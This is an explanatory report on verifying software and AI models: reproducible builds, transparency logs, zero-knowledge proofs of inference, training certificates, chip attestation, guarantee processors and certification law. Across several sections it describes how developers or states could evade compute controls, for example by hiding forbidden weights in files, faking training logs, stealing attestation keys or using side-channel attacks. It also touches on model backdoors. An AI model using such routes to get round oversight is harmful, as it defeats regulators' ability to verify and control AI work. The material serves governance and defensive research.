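A compiler can add harmful code to the binary even if reviewers read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler that added a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program.

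Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have found this trick, so Thompson added another. The compiler also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted both tricks into the new binary. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the infected compiler would still get an infected compiler. Compilers have since spread malicious code in practice, and wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions cases involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

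The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for such infections, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, made by compiling its source code s with A itself, and T is an unrelated compiler. The test has three steps:

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. As a file, B differs from A because T chooses different machine instructions. But it should translate programs in exactly the same way as A, since both come from s.
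2. Compile s with B to get C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A is clean, C and A are identical, because compilers that translate in the same way produced both from the same source code. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T does not, B and C are clean and C differs from A. T may be slow or full of unrelated bugs, as long as it translates s correctly. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to infect T with a matching trick.

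The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to check that s is harmless.

Another approach is to build every tool from a starting program small enough for a person to check. Malka describes how developers of the Linux distribution Guix start from a 357-byte binary, use it to build a simple assembler, and continue through more capable tools to a modern C compiler. They still have to trust the processor and operating system that run the first step. A proof about the final binary itself, like Anthropic's for cJSON, removes the need to trust the compiler, but few programs have such a proof.

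### How far reproducible builds have spread

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists timestamps in the binary as by far the most common cause, followed by the names of folders on the builder's computer.

In May 2026, Debian, a large Linux distribution, began blocking new packages from its next release if its rebuilding service cannot reproduce them (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers explained in a follow-up that developers can ask for exceptions, and Levsen notes that older unreproducible packages may stay for now.

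Progress elsewhere is very uneven. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, gives figures for the Nix package collection and the Android app repository IzzyOnDroid. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main Python package registry. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) covers recipes for Docker images, which bundle a program with nearly everything it needs to run.

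| Software | Share rebuilt exactly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages for standard PC processors | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Nix packages, in 2024 | up to 93% | Reproducible Builds |
| IzzyOnDroid apps | 66.7% | Reproducible Builds |
| Popular Python releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Dietrich and colleagues |
| Docker images | 2.7% | *It's Not Just Timestamps* |

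Many of the failures are harmless. When Dietrich and colleagues ignored differences that should not matter, they matched 60.2 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9 per cent of the other's, counting only rebuilds from equivalent source code. But a certifier who accepts near matches has to trust the program that decides which differences are harmless, and must then sign the hash of the file that users receive.

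Finding out what to rebuild is often the harder problem. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to verify 34,005 packages from four registries, using only information available to outsiders. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published package only in details such as timestamps, documentation or other content that never runs. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, they could rebuild only 49.1 per cent of those from PyPI, and 64.6 per cent of these rebuilds matched, so they verified about 32 per cent. They verified about 27 per cent for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 65 per cent for Crates.io, the Rust registry, whose packages usually record the version of the source code they came from. The sample left out packages with no public repository.

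Most incomplete rebuilds failed because the exact source version could not be found. When a completed rebuild differed from the published package, the most common cause was a different version of a build tool. For example, one package's developers had used Cython 3.2.3, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C files. Signed records of origin help identify the source, but only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages had them. A certifier could avoid these problems by requiring developers to submit a full list of their tools and build commands with the source code.

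The certifier should also keep copies of the tools. In July 2026 Reproducible Builds described an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the repository F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. Researchers could still rebuild 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those rebuilds were identical to the originals, so outsiders could confirm about 78 per cent of the versions. Missing components caused most of the failed builds.

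A distributor can also change a program after its developers have built it. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for Signal. Any certificate has to identify the file that reaches the user's phone, which may differ from the one the developers compiled.

Users can require that a package be rebuilt before they install it. A demonstration for Debian installs a package only after two independent rebuilders have signed statements that they reproduced it. An attacker would then have to compromise both rebuilders, or a compiler that both of them use.

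### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash identifies a binary reliably only if nobody can make two files with the same hash. Researchers have made such pairs for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. With either function, an attacker could prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review, and later substitute the other. No two files with the same SHA-256 hash are publicly known, and SHA-256 is the usual choice today.

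Trusting the signature means trusting whoever holds the key. A thief could steal the certifier's key and sign an altered program, or a government could order the certifier to sign one for a single person. The victim's machine would accept the altered program, and other people might never see it.

A public log makes such a secret version much harder to hide, because the machine rejects any program whose hash is missing from the log. The log needs a way to prove that it contains an entry without sending the whole list. Suppose it has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, and let H be the hash function. The operator computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes those two results together to get a single number, the root:

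root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends d and H(a, b). The machine computes H(c, d), hashes H(a, b) and H(c, d) together, and checks that the result equals the root. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that a new root includes all the earlier entries unchanged, so the operator cannot secretly delete one.

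A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the victim and one for everyone else. Independent witnesses can prevent this if they sign each root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed, and if machines accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose false website certificates. According to Levsen, logs for sharing and comparing rebuilders' results in Debian were still future work in May 2026.

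Recording a program in the log also doesn't involve evaluating it. Everyone can see the entry for a harmful program, but somebody has to examine it, and the program may already have run by then.

Even if the machine checks the hash, an attacker has other options. One is to install an old version that is in the log but has a known security flaw, so certificates need to expire or be revocable. Another is to exploit a bug after the program has started, since the hash covers the file and not what later happens in memory. Some certified programs can also run other programs. For example, a machine that allows the standard Python interpreter will run any Python script unless it checks the scripts too.

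### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses much of this chain in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that it will use a person's data only to answer the request, and that not even its own staff can see the data.

Apple records the hash of every production version of the server software in an append-only public log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers that have proved they run logged software can read it. The proof relies on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of which software has been loaded on the machine.

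Apple promised to publish each version's binaries within 90 days of its log entry. It has also published the source code of some security-critical parts, and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on their own Macs. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Outsiders can therefore check that a published binary has the logged hash, study how it handles data and try to attack it. Apple keeps most of the source code private, so they cannot rebuild the whole system and have to analyse much of it as machine code. They also have to trust that Apple's chips report accurately and that nobody has tampered with the servers. If Apple used the full 90 days, a harmful version could run for that long before researchers could inspect it.

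This is still much stronger than an ordinary privacy policy, because if Apple deployed software that recorded people's requests, the log would contain permanent evidence of it. Outsiders can inspect the software, but Apple writes the rule, builds the software and approves each release, so there is no outside certifier.

### Programs whose owners keep them secret

AI companies rarely publish the weights of their most advanced models, and many firms treat source code as a trade secret. One alternative to publication is confidential review, in which assessors study the program under a secrecy agreement and then publish a signed statement that includes the program's hash.

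The review has to cover the version that people use. From 2010, a British centre under government oversight examined the source code of telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Its oversight board reported in 2018 that nobody could be confident that Huawei had built the software running in British networks from exactly this source code. The reviewers had full access to the source code, but Huawei's build process was not good enough to connect it to the binaries.

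For calculations, cryptography offers another option. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a secret model starts by publishing a commitment to its weights, c = H(w, r), where w is the weights and r is a random number that prevents anyone from testing guesses about w. For an input x and an output y, the owner then proves this statement:

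∃w, r (H(w, r) = c ∧ f(w, x) = y)

Here f is the network's calculation. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the output y. If assessors have approved those weights, users can check that a company has not secretly substituted a cheaper or altered model.

In many of these systems, the owner writes the calculation as a list of additions and multiplications and encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials. If every step is right, certain combinations of these polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the verifier can compare them at a single random point. The owner must commit to the polynomials before learning the point. With p possible points, a false claim passes with probability at most d/p. For a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ possible points, that is about 3 in 10³⁰. The owner adds random numbers to the polynomials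 so that their values at that point reveal nothing about the weights.

These proofs are small and quick to check, but producing them takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. The 2025 paper "zkPyTorch" reported about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token reply that the model can write in seconds would take about 21 hours to prove. Proving times have dropped quickly for small models. "zkGPT", also from 2025, reported a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, more than a hundred times faster than a system from the previous year.

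A regulator could reduce the cost by demanding proofs for only a random sample of replies. The company would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the regulator had chosen. If the regulator checks one reply in a thousand and the company has used the wrong model for 5,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

This would detect widespread cheating, but probably not a single altered reply to a targeted user. Even a proof for every reply would show only that the approved model had produced it, so dangerous medical advice from that model would still pass the check.

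### Proof-carrying data

Many calculations pass through several machines with different owners. In *Proof-carrying data*, Chiesa and Tromer (2012) proposed that each machine attach a short proof to every message it sends. The proof shows that the message and all the calculations behind it obeyed a rule. Each machine checks the proofs it receives and produces a new one that also covers its own step, so the recipient of the final result has only one short proof to check.

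One of their example rules requires that every program involved have a valid signature from the system's administrator. This is close to running only certified programs, except that the recipient checks a program's result instead of checking the program before it runs. The recipient doesn't need to trust the processors or operating systems that produced the result.

The method can stop others from accepting a forbidden program's results, but it cannot stop a machine's owner from running the program in private. Chiesa and Tromer suggest using it at a boundary, for example by inspecting every network packet that leaves a room full of computers and blocking those without a valid proof. A data centre could do the same at its connection to the internet.

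Proofs that build on earlier proofs were known to be possible in 2012, but the design at the time required every party to have a simple signing device, and the underlying methods were too slow to use. Some cryptocurrencies now use such proofs. The method is still impractical for most AI work because proving a large neural network's calculations takes too much computation.

### How a model was trained

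Even if a developer published everything about a model's training, outsiders could not check it by rebuilding the model. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and that retraining a large model would be very expensive. A developer could therefore publish a clean dataset and falsely claim that a model came from it, and nobody could disprove the claim by retraining the model.

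Their prototype, AICert, is a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the security company Mithril. It records the training as it happens, using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers:

1. When the server starts, the chip stores hashes of its basic software, so later changes to that software would show.
2. The system records hashes of the training code and data.
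3. After training, it records the hash of the finished weights.
4. The chip signs a certificate that ties these hashes together.

Anyone with the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. Someone who also has access to the data can check that it is the data named in the certificate. Mithril Security's *AICert* suggests storing the certificates on a public ledger, where they would work much like the log entries for ordinary programs.

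The 2024 prototype covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that training introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project does not detect poisoned data. The certificate can prove which data the developer used, but somebody still has to examine that data. A backdoor could also come from the original model, whose own training has no certificate.

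A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a model was trained correctly without relying on a security chip or revealing the data. In 2024 a group including the cryptographer Jonathan Katz reported that their system took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Training certificates for large models will therefore depend on secure hardware for now.

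## Hardware that checks which program runs

A log of approved binaries is useful only if machines report accurately what they have loaded. Software alone cannot guarantee this, because someone who alters the operating system can make it report the hash of the original. The check has to start in a part of the machine that the owner cannot easily change, which in practice means the chip.

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that demand a proof, but those on sale today only check signatures and report hashes.

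### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The check starts with a secret signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU at the factory, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. No software can read the key, and the chip uses it to sign reports about itself.

When the machine starts, a procedure called secure boot checks each layer of software before running it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the root of trust, a small fixed part of the GPU, first checks that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The main computer likewise checks the program that loads its operating system, then the operating system's core and the drivers. If a signature is missing or wrong, the software doesn't load.

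Secure boot enforces the manufacturer's choice of software, but it doesn't tell anyone else what is running. For that, the machine also measures each layer by hashing it. The chip keeps a number m that software can extend but not overwrite. It starts at 0. Before each layer runs, the layer below computes its hash h and replaces m with H(m, h). If the firmware, the operating system and the program have hashes f, o and p, the result is

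m = H(H(H(0, f), o), p)

Changing any layer changes m. An altered operating system cannot cover its tracks, because the firmware recorded its hash before it started.

Suppose a regulator wants to know what a machine in the data centre has loaded. Remote attestation takes four steps:

1. The regulator sends the machine a new random number, r.
2. The chip signs m and r together with its secret key.
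3. The regulator checks the signature, and checks the manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The regulator compares m with the values for approved software.

Without the challenge r, the owner could record one good report and resend it every day while running something else. Even with r, the owner could forward the challenge to a machine running the correct program and pass on its answer. To prevent this, the software being checked creates a new encryption key pair and includes the public key in the signed report. Only the machine that produced the report can then read what the regulator encrypts with that key.

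A secure enclave protects the program while it runs. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, from reading it. The industry calls this confidential computing and developed it for customers who rent a cloud company's computers but don't want the company to see their data.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it behaves well. A server running the infected release of xz could have produced a valid report with the expected hash. NVIDIA also notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it misses later attacks on the running program.

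Attestation also does not stop the owner from loading a different program and declining to send a report. It restricts a machine only if someone withholds something the machine needs until it sends an approved report. For example, a company can release the key that decrypts its model's weights only to machines that send such a report. But a regulator has no such key to withhold from a data centre that trains its own models.

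### A guard chip in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also refuse to run a program. The design, called flexHEG, develops an idea of Dalrymple's, and ARIA commissioned the work. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that checks, reports on or restricts what the AI chip does. Unlike an AI chip, which is enormously complicated and whose design is a trade secret, the guarantee processor can be relatively small and slow, with a published design that anyone can inspect.

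*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours placing the guarantee processor on the only path by which data enters and leaves the enclosure. It would encrypt all outgoing data and give the decryption key only to permitted recipients. This suits the data centre's rule about unlisted addresses, since the guarantee processor could enforce the approved list without any information about the customer's program.

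The most detailed example is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its capability that EU law also uses. When many chips work together, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and updates a count only when it receives a higher one. For a million chips, each processor's list of counts takes up about 30 megabytes.

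A developer could try to get around the limit by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for any large amount of outside data, or else delay its use. If each run may use 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ in successive runs.

Other rules depend on the kind of work the chip is doing. A guarantee processor could try to infer this from power use and network traffic, but a developer could keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passed. Alternatively, the developer could declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could recompute a random part of the results to check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne point out that this avoids the limits set by Rice's theorem, because the guarantee processor records what the program did and doesn't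 have to predict what it will do.

The kind of enclosure needed depends on whether the guarantee processor only reports violations or also enforces the rules. For reporting, tampering only has to leave visible traces, as with the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. An owner who wants to hide a violation then risks discovery. Enforcement has to work even against an owner who doesn't mind being discovered, so the enclosure must disable the AI chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. It might do this by sending a destructive voltage through the chip or by permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses inside it.

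Such a box is hard to build. A current AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Ideally nobody could open the box, even for repairs, so a box with many chips would need spares inside. A false alarm would also destroy working hardware.

Signed updates can change the rules in the guarantee processor. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and the processor installs an update only if it has valid signatures from at least three of them. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update can change who signs the next one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it receives updates regularly, such as every three months. In this example, any three governments could then stop every chip by refusing to sign.

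Building all this into new AI chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting would be faster. They prefer to retrofit the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because cloud companies already swap in their own versions. But the card handles traffic between servers, so it can monitor much less of what passes between chips inside one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one retrofittable version in under two years.

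### Certificates for work already done

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how rival states could check each other's large AI projects without seeing each other's secrets. They describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features in the AI chips, and two use separate devices that either tap the network or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

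The layer inside the chips would produce workload certificates. A workload certificate is a signed record of how a chip produced a result, for example that certain weights came from certain code and data. AICert, described earlier, is a limited version. The fuller procedure has four parts:

1. The developer declares whether the job is training or use of a finished model, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
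2. System software, which secure boot keeps in place, checks the declaration against the code and the data as the job runs.
3. The software runs any tests the rule requires, such as a safety evaluation, or signs a log so that someone can run them later.
4. A further mechanism shows that the developer has handed over all the certificates.

The second part is difficult because a developer can disguise what leaves the machine, for example by hiding forbidden weights inside a harmless-looking file. The software therefore has to track what happens inside the cluster as well as what comes out. Baker and colleagues list the general version of this task as an unsolved problem.

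For the fourth part, the chip could keep a count of its certificates that nobody can reduce. Another option is to compare the chip-hours covered by the certificates with the total available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates cover 6.5 million and the owner says the chips ran almost continuously, the owner has to explain the other 700,000, which is equivalent to about 970 chips running all month.

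This method works only if the regulator knows how many chips there are and the developer doesn't overstate the time each job used. A developer could hide a forbidden run by declaring a permitted run twice, or by padding that run's code with calculations the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates and useless code, and think the useless code is harder to catch.

### Re-running a sample

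If nobody trusts the chip's own reports, an inspector can check a training log by repeating parts of the training. Developers normally save snapshots of the model's weights at intervals, so the inspector can pick two consecutive snapshots, rerun the training from the first with the logged code and data, and check whether it produces the second.

Suppose the log has 100,000 segments and the developer has falsified 1 per cent of them. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 0.99, so the chance that 300 random samples include at least one false segment is

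1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The inspector repeats only 0.3 per cent of the training. The same 300 samples would work equally well for a log ten times as long, because the chance of finding a false segment depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on their number.

Sampling can easily miss rare falsifications. If a developer joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one, only the segment at the join is false, and a sample of 300 segments out of 100,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend running quick tests on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

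As with sampled replies, the developer must commit to the log before learning the inspector's choices. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the hardware stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer must later produce snapshots that match the hashes and use code and data to explain how each snapshot led to the next.

Even a perfect match does not prove that the training took place. The declared "training" code might copy finished weights from a file disguised as data, and the inspector would get the same weights by rerunning it. To make such tricks harder, the inspector can require random starting weights and a random order for the training data. A model also tends to memorise its most recent training data, so the inspector can test each snapshot for that. Baker and colleagues say that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks may appear.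 A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

Accurate logs may also fail to match, because results vary slightly between chips and from run to run. The inspector therefore needs similar hardware and has to allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove most of this randomness with little overhead when running a finished model.

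The log contains the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer and the inspector would need a computer they both trust. In one arrangement, the inspector supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what leaves the room and lets the inspector take out little more than a "pass" or "fail".

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms in April and rated each on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. These are the ones that matter most here:

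| Mechanism | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now | Continuous coverage, because inspections take a lot of labour |
| Remote attestation with commercial chips | Near-term | Resistance to a state that has the chip in its possession |
| Attesting whole AI jobs in enclaves | Needs research | Support for large clusters |
| Checking logs of training | Needs research | A method that is both efficient and provably secure |
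| Guarantee processors | Needs research | Strong physical security, which could take several years |
| Training runs that several parties must approve with their keys | Speculative | Any prototype |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are largely in the lower half. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expected that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers had built real versions and tested them against attacks.

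One of these limits, on jobs spread over several GPUs, has eased. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support such jobs, and a year later Ansari still called this the central limitation. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU support for three of its data-centre chips. For the older two, the H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers a mode that attests eight GPUs and the switches between them but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell systems also support up to eight GPUs, and they encrypt those links. In NVIDIA's tests on Blackwell, turning the protection on reduced a large language model's output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent.

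The latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA says that the system is in full production and that its protection covers the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it was announced at the CES trade show in 2026 and that it encrypts every connection between its processors.

A rack is still small compared with a frontier training run. NVIDIA and a partner are planning an installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 such racks. To certify a job across all of them, somebody has to combine the racks' reports and show that no unreported machine took part. Petrie and Aarne's design does this by giving every guarantee processor a list of the machines in the job and letting it exchange keys only with those machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips require a certificate from each other before sharing work.

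### When the owner is the attacker

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from software on somebody else's machine. Under a certification scheme, the person with the most reason to cheat may own the building that houses the machine, and so have physical access to it. Petrie and Aarne observed in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its version of confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

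Later that year, three academic projects called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail defeated enclaves on Intel and AMD server processors, using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. The enclaves no longer kept their data secret, and their attestation reports no longer proved what was running. TEE.fail worked on current servers with the latest security updates. It extracted keys that sign attestation reports, and the researchers used them to make unprotected work look as if it were running under NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside the GPU. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against attacks of this kind.

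Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence when a state cheats. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. Random inspections can detect tampering on that scale. If an owner has altered 1,000 of 10,000 servers and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one altered server, provided that they recognise the signs.

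The argument is much weaker against key theft. An owner who opens one server to copy its key has a 0.5 per cent chance of being caught by the same inspection, and can sign false reports for as long as the key is valid. A regulator could limit the damage by keeping a register of keys, accepting no more than one machine's work from each, and cancelling any key that turns up in two places. Security cameras would also help, because they cover every server rather than a sample.

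Some attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's timing or power use, leave no marks. Ansari lists a series of these side-channel attacks, and related ones, on Intel's SGX enclaves. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Manufacturers can fix some of these with firmware updates, but flaws in the circuits usually stay for the life of the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

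Many security flaws come from features that make processors faster. A guarantee processor can do without those features, which is a good reason to put the checks on a separate chip. Baker and colleagues also found that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release. Doing so would be a fairly cheap improvement.

### Machines outside the scheme

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so earlier chips lack it. Baker and colleagues would monitor those earlier chips with devices outside the chip. A network tap could record a sample of the traffic between servers. Recording all of it is impractical, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A power meter could show whether the chips were drawing more power than the declared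 jobs required. Both sides would have to examine the devices, since a tap could also be used for spying.

None of this helps with a data centre that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to spot, because very few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that they stay there.

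A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. But anyone who has extracted the chip's key can answer from a computer near the server while the chip is on another continent. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

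Small sites matter more as developers learn to train one model across many places. Ansari mentions companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the technique makes it harder to say how small a site inspectors can safely ignore. To detect undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues rely partly on the fact that a secret project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it.

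### Trusting the designer and the factory

Every check so far relies on the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. If the manufacturer keeps a copy of each chip's secret key, it can forge any report. It also normally decides which firmware passes secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could hand this power to a regulator by cancelling its own firmware-signing key. However, outsiders can't tell from a chip's behaviour whether it has a hidden backdoor.

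The first stage of secure boot has the same weakness as Thompson's compiler. Each stage measures the next, but the first has to measure itself, so malicious firmware could report the hash of the clean version. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors take a random sample of chips, remove the layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. This destroys the chips, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with details a few nanometres across. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the security component, or by assigning each layer to a different team with its own copy of the chip.

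A match shows only that the factory followed the design. Someone still has to look for backdoors in the design itself, which is why both flexHEG papers insist on open designs. Ansari notes that open designs for a root of trust already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. Formally verifying a component this small is more realistic than verifying a whole AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a further precaution for rivals who don't trust each other's factories. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions in each enclosure, and the majority would decide, so a backdoor in one of them would not be enough to get a forbidden program approved. But they warn that using more suppliers may make sabotage more likely, since a single compromised processor might stop the AI chip from working.

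## Who writes the rules, issues certificates and holds the keys

A guarantee processor enforces any rules that have a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing keys decides what an AI chip may run. No government operates such a scheme yet, but governments already certify other software against legal rules, and people have argued for more than twenty years about computers that can block programs from running.

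### Who certifies software today

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment before a developer puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Usually the developer carries it out. For example, a company that sells a program for scoring loan applicants checks its own risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy against the Act. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. A developer of facial recognition software needs an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, unless it has fully followed official European standards. AI inside a medical device goes through the existing procedure for such devices, which often involves a notified body.

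The Act's own requirements are general, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards organisations are writing the detail, and a system that meets an official standard is legally presumed to comply. In practice, then, committees write many of the rules, and companies supply many of the experts on those committees.

The committees are late, which is a main reason the EU has agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. For listed uses such as lending and recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. General-purpose models need no conformity assessment. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for "systemic risks" and reduce them.

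An EU assessment stays valid until the system undergoes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the developer did not originally plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A system that continues to learn can keep its assessment if the developer described the changes in advance. The assessment therefore lasts until somebody judges an edit to be substantial, whereas a certificate tied to a hash lapses after any edit.

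Aviation is much stricter. Regulators in the US and Europe approve software as part of an aircraft, and accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that it is fit to fly. The standard has five levels, based on what a failure could cause. At the top level, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. They must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten conditions, that takes at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Since 2011, developers have been able to replace some tests with formal proofs. After changing the software, they work out which parts the change affects and verify those again.

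All this checking starts from the requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. False readings triggered it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The code met its requirements, but Boeing had underestimated the danger when it wrote them. The US regulator had also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees.

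AI certification has less to build on. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the full report of the AI Certification Working Group, criticises AI standards for mostly covering how an organisation makes decisions and leaving open whether the goal is safety, efficiency or profit. It cites a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, and a developer free to choose among them can pick a convenient one. The group argues that governments should set the objectives because only they have democratic backing, and suggests that they could also license private certifiers. It warns that few people understand both AI and certification, so governments would have to train and pay staff first. The group also calls for a shared description of who is responsible for what when several companies contribute to one AI system, because an assessor otherwise doesn't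 know whom to ask.

The group also observes that people often mistake a certificate for a company's procedures for a certificate for its product. The PIP breast implant scandal shows how much this can matter. In 2010 French authorities found that the manufacturer had been using industrial silicone. A notified body had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times in ten years, but it announced every visit in advance and never had the implants inspected. For AI, the group recommends joint certificates that cover both the procedures and the specific product.

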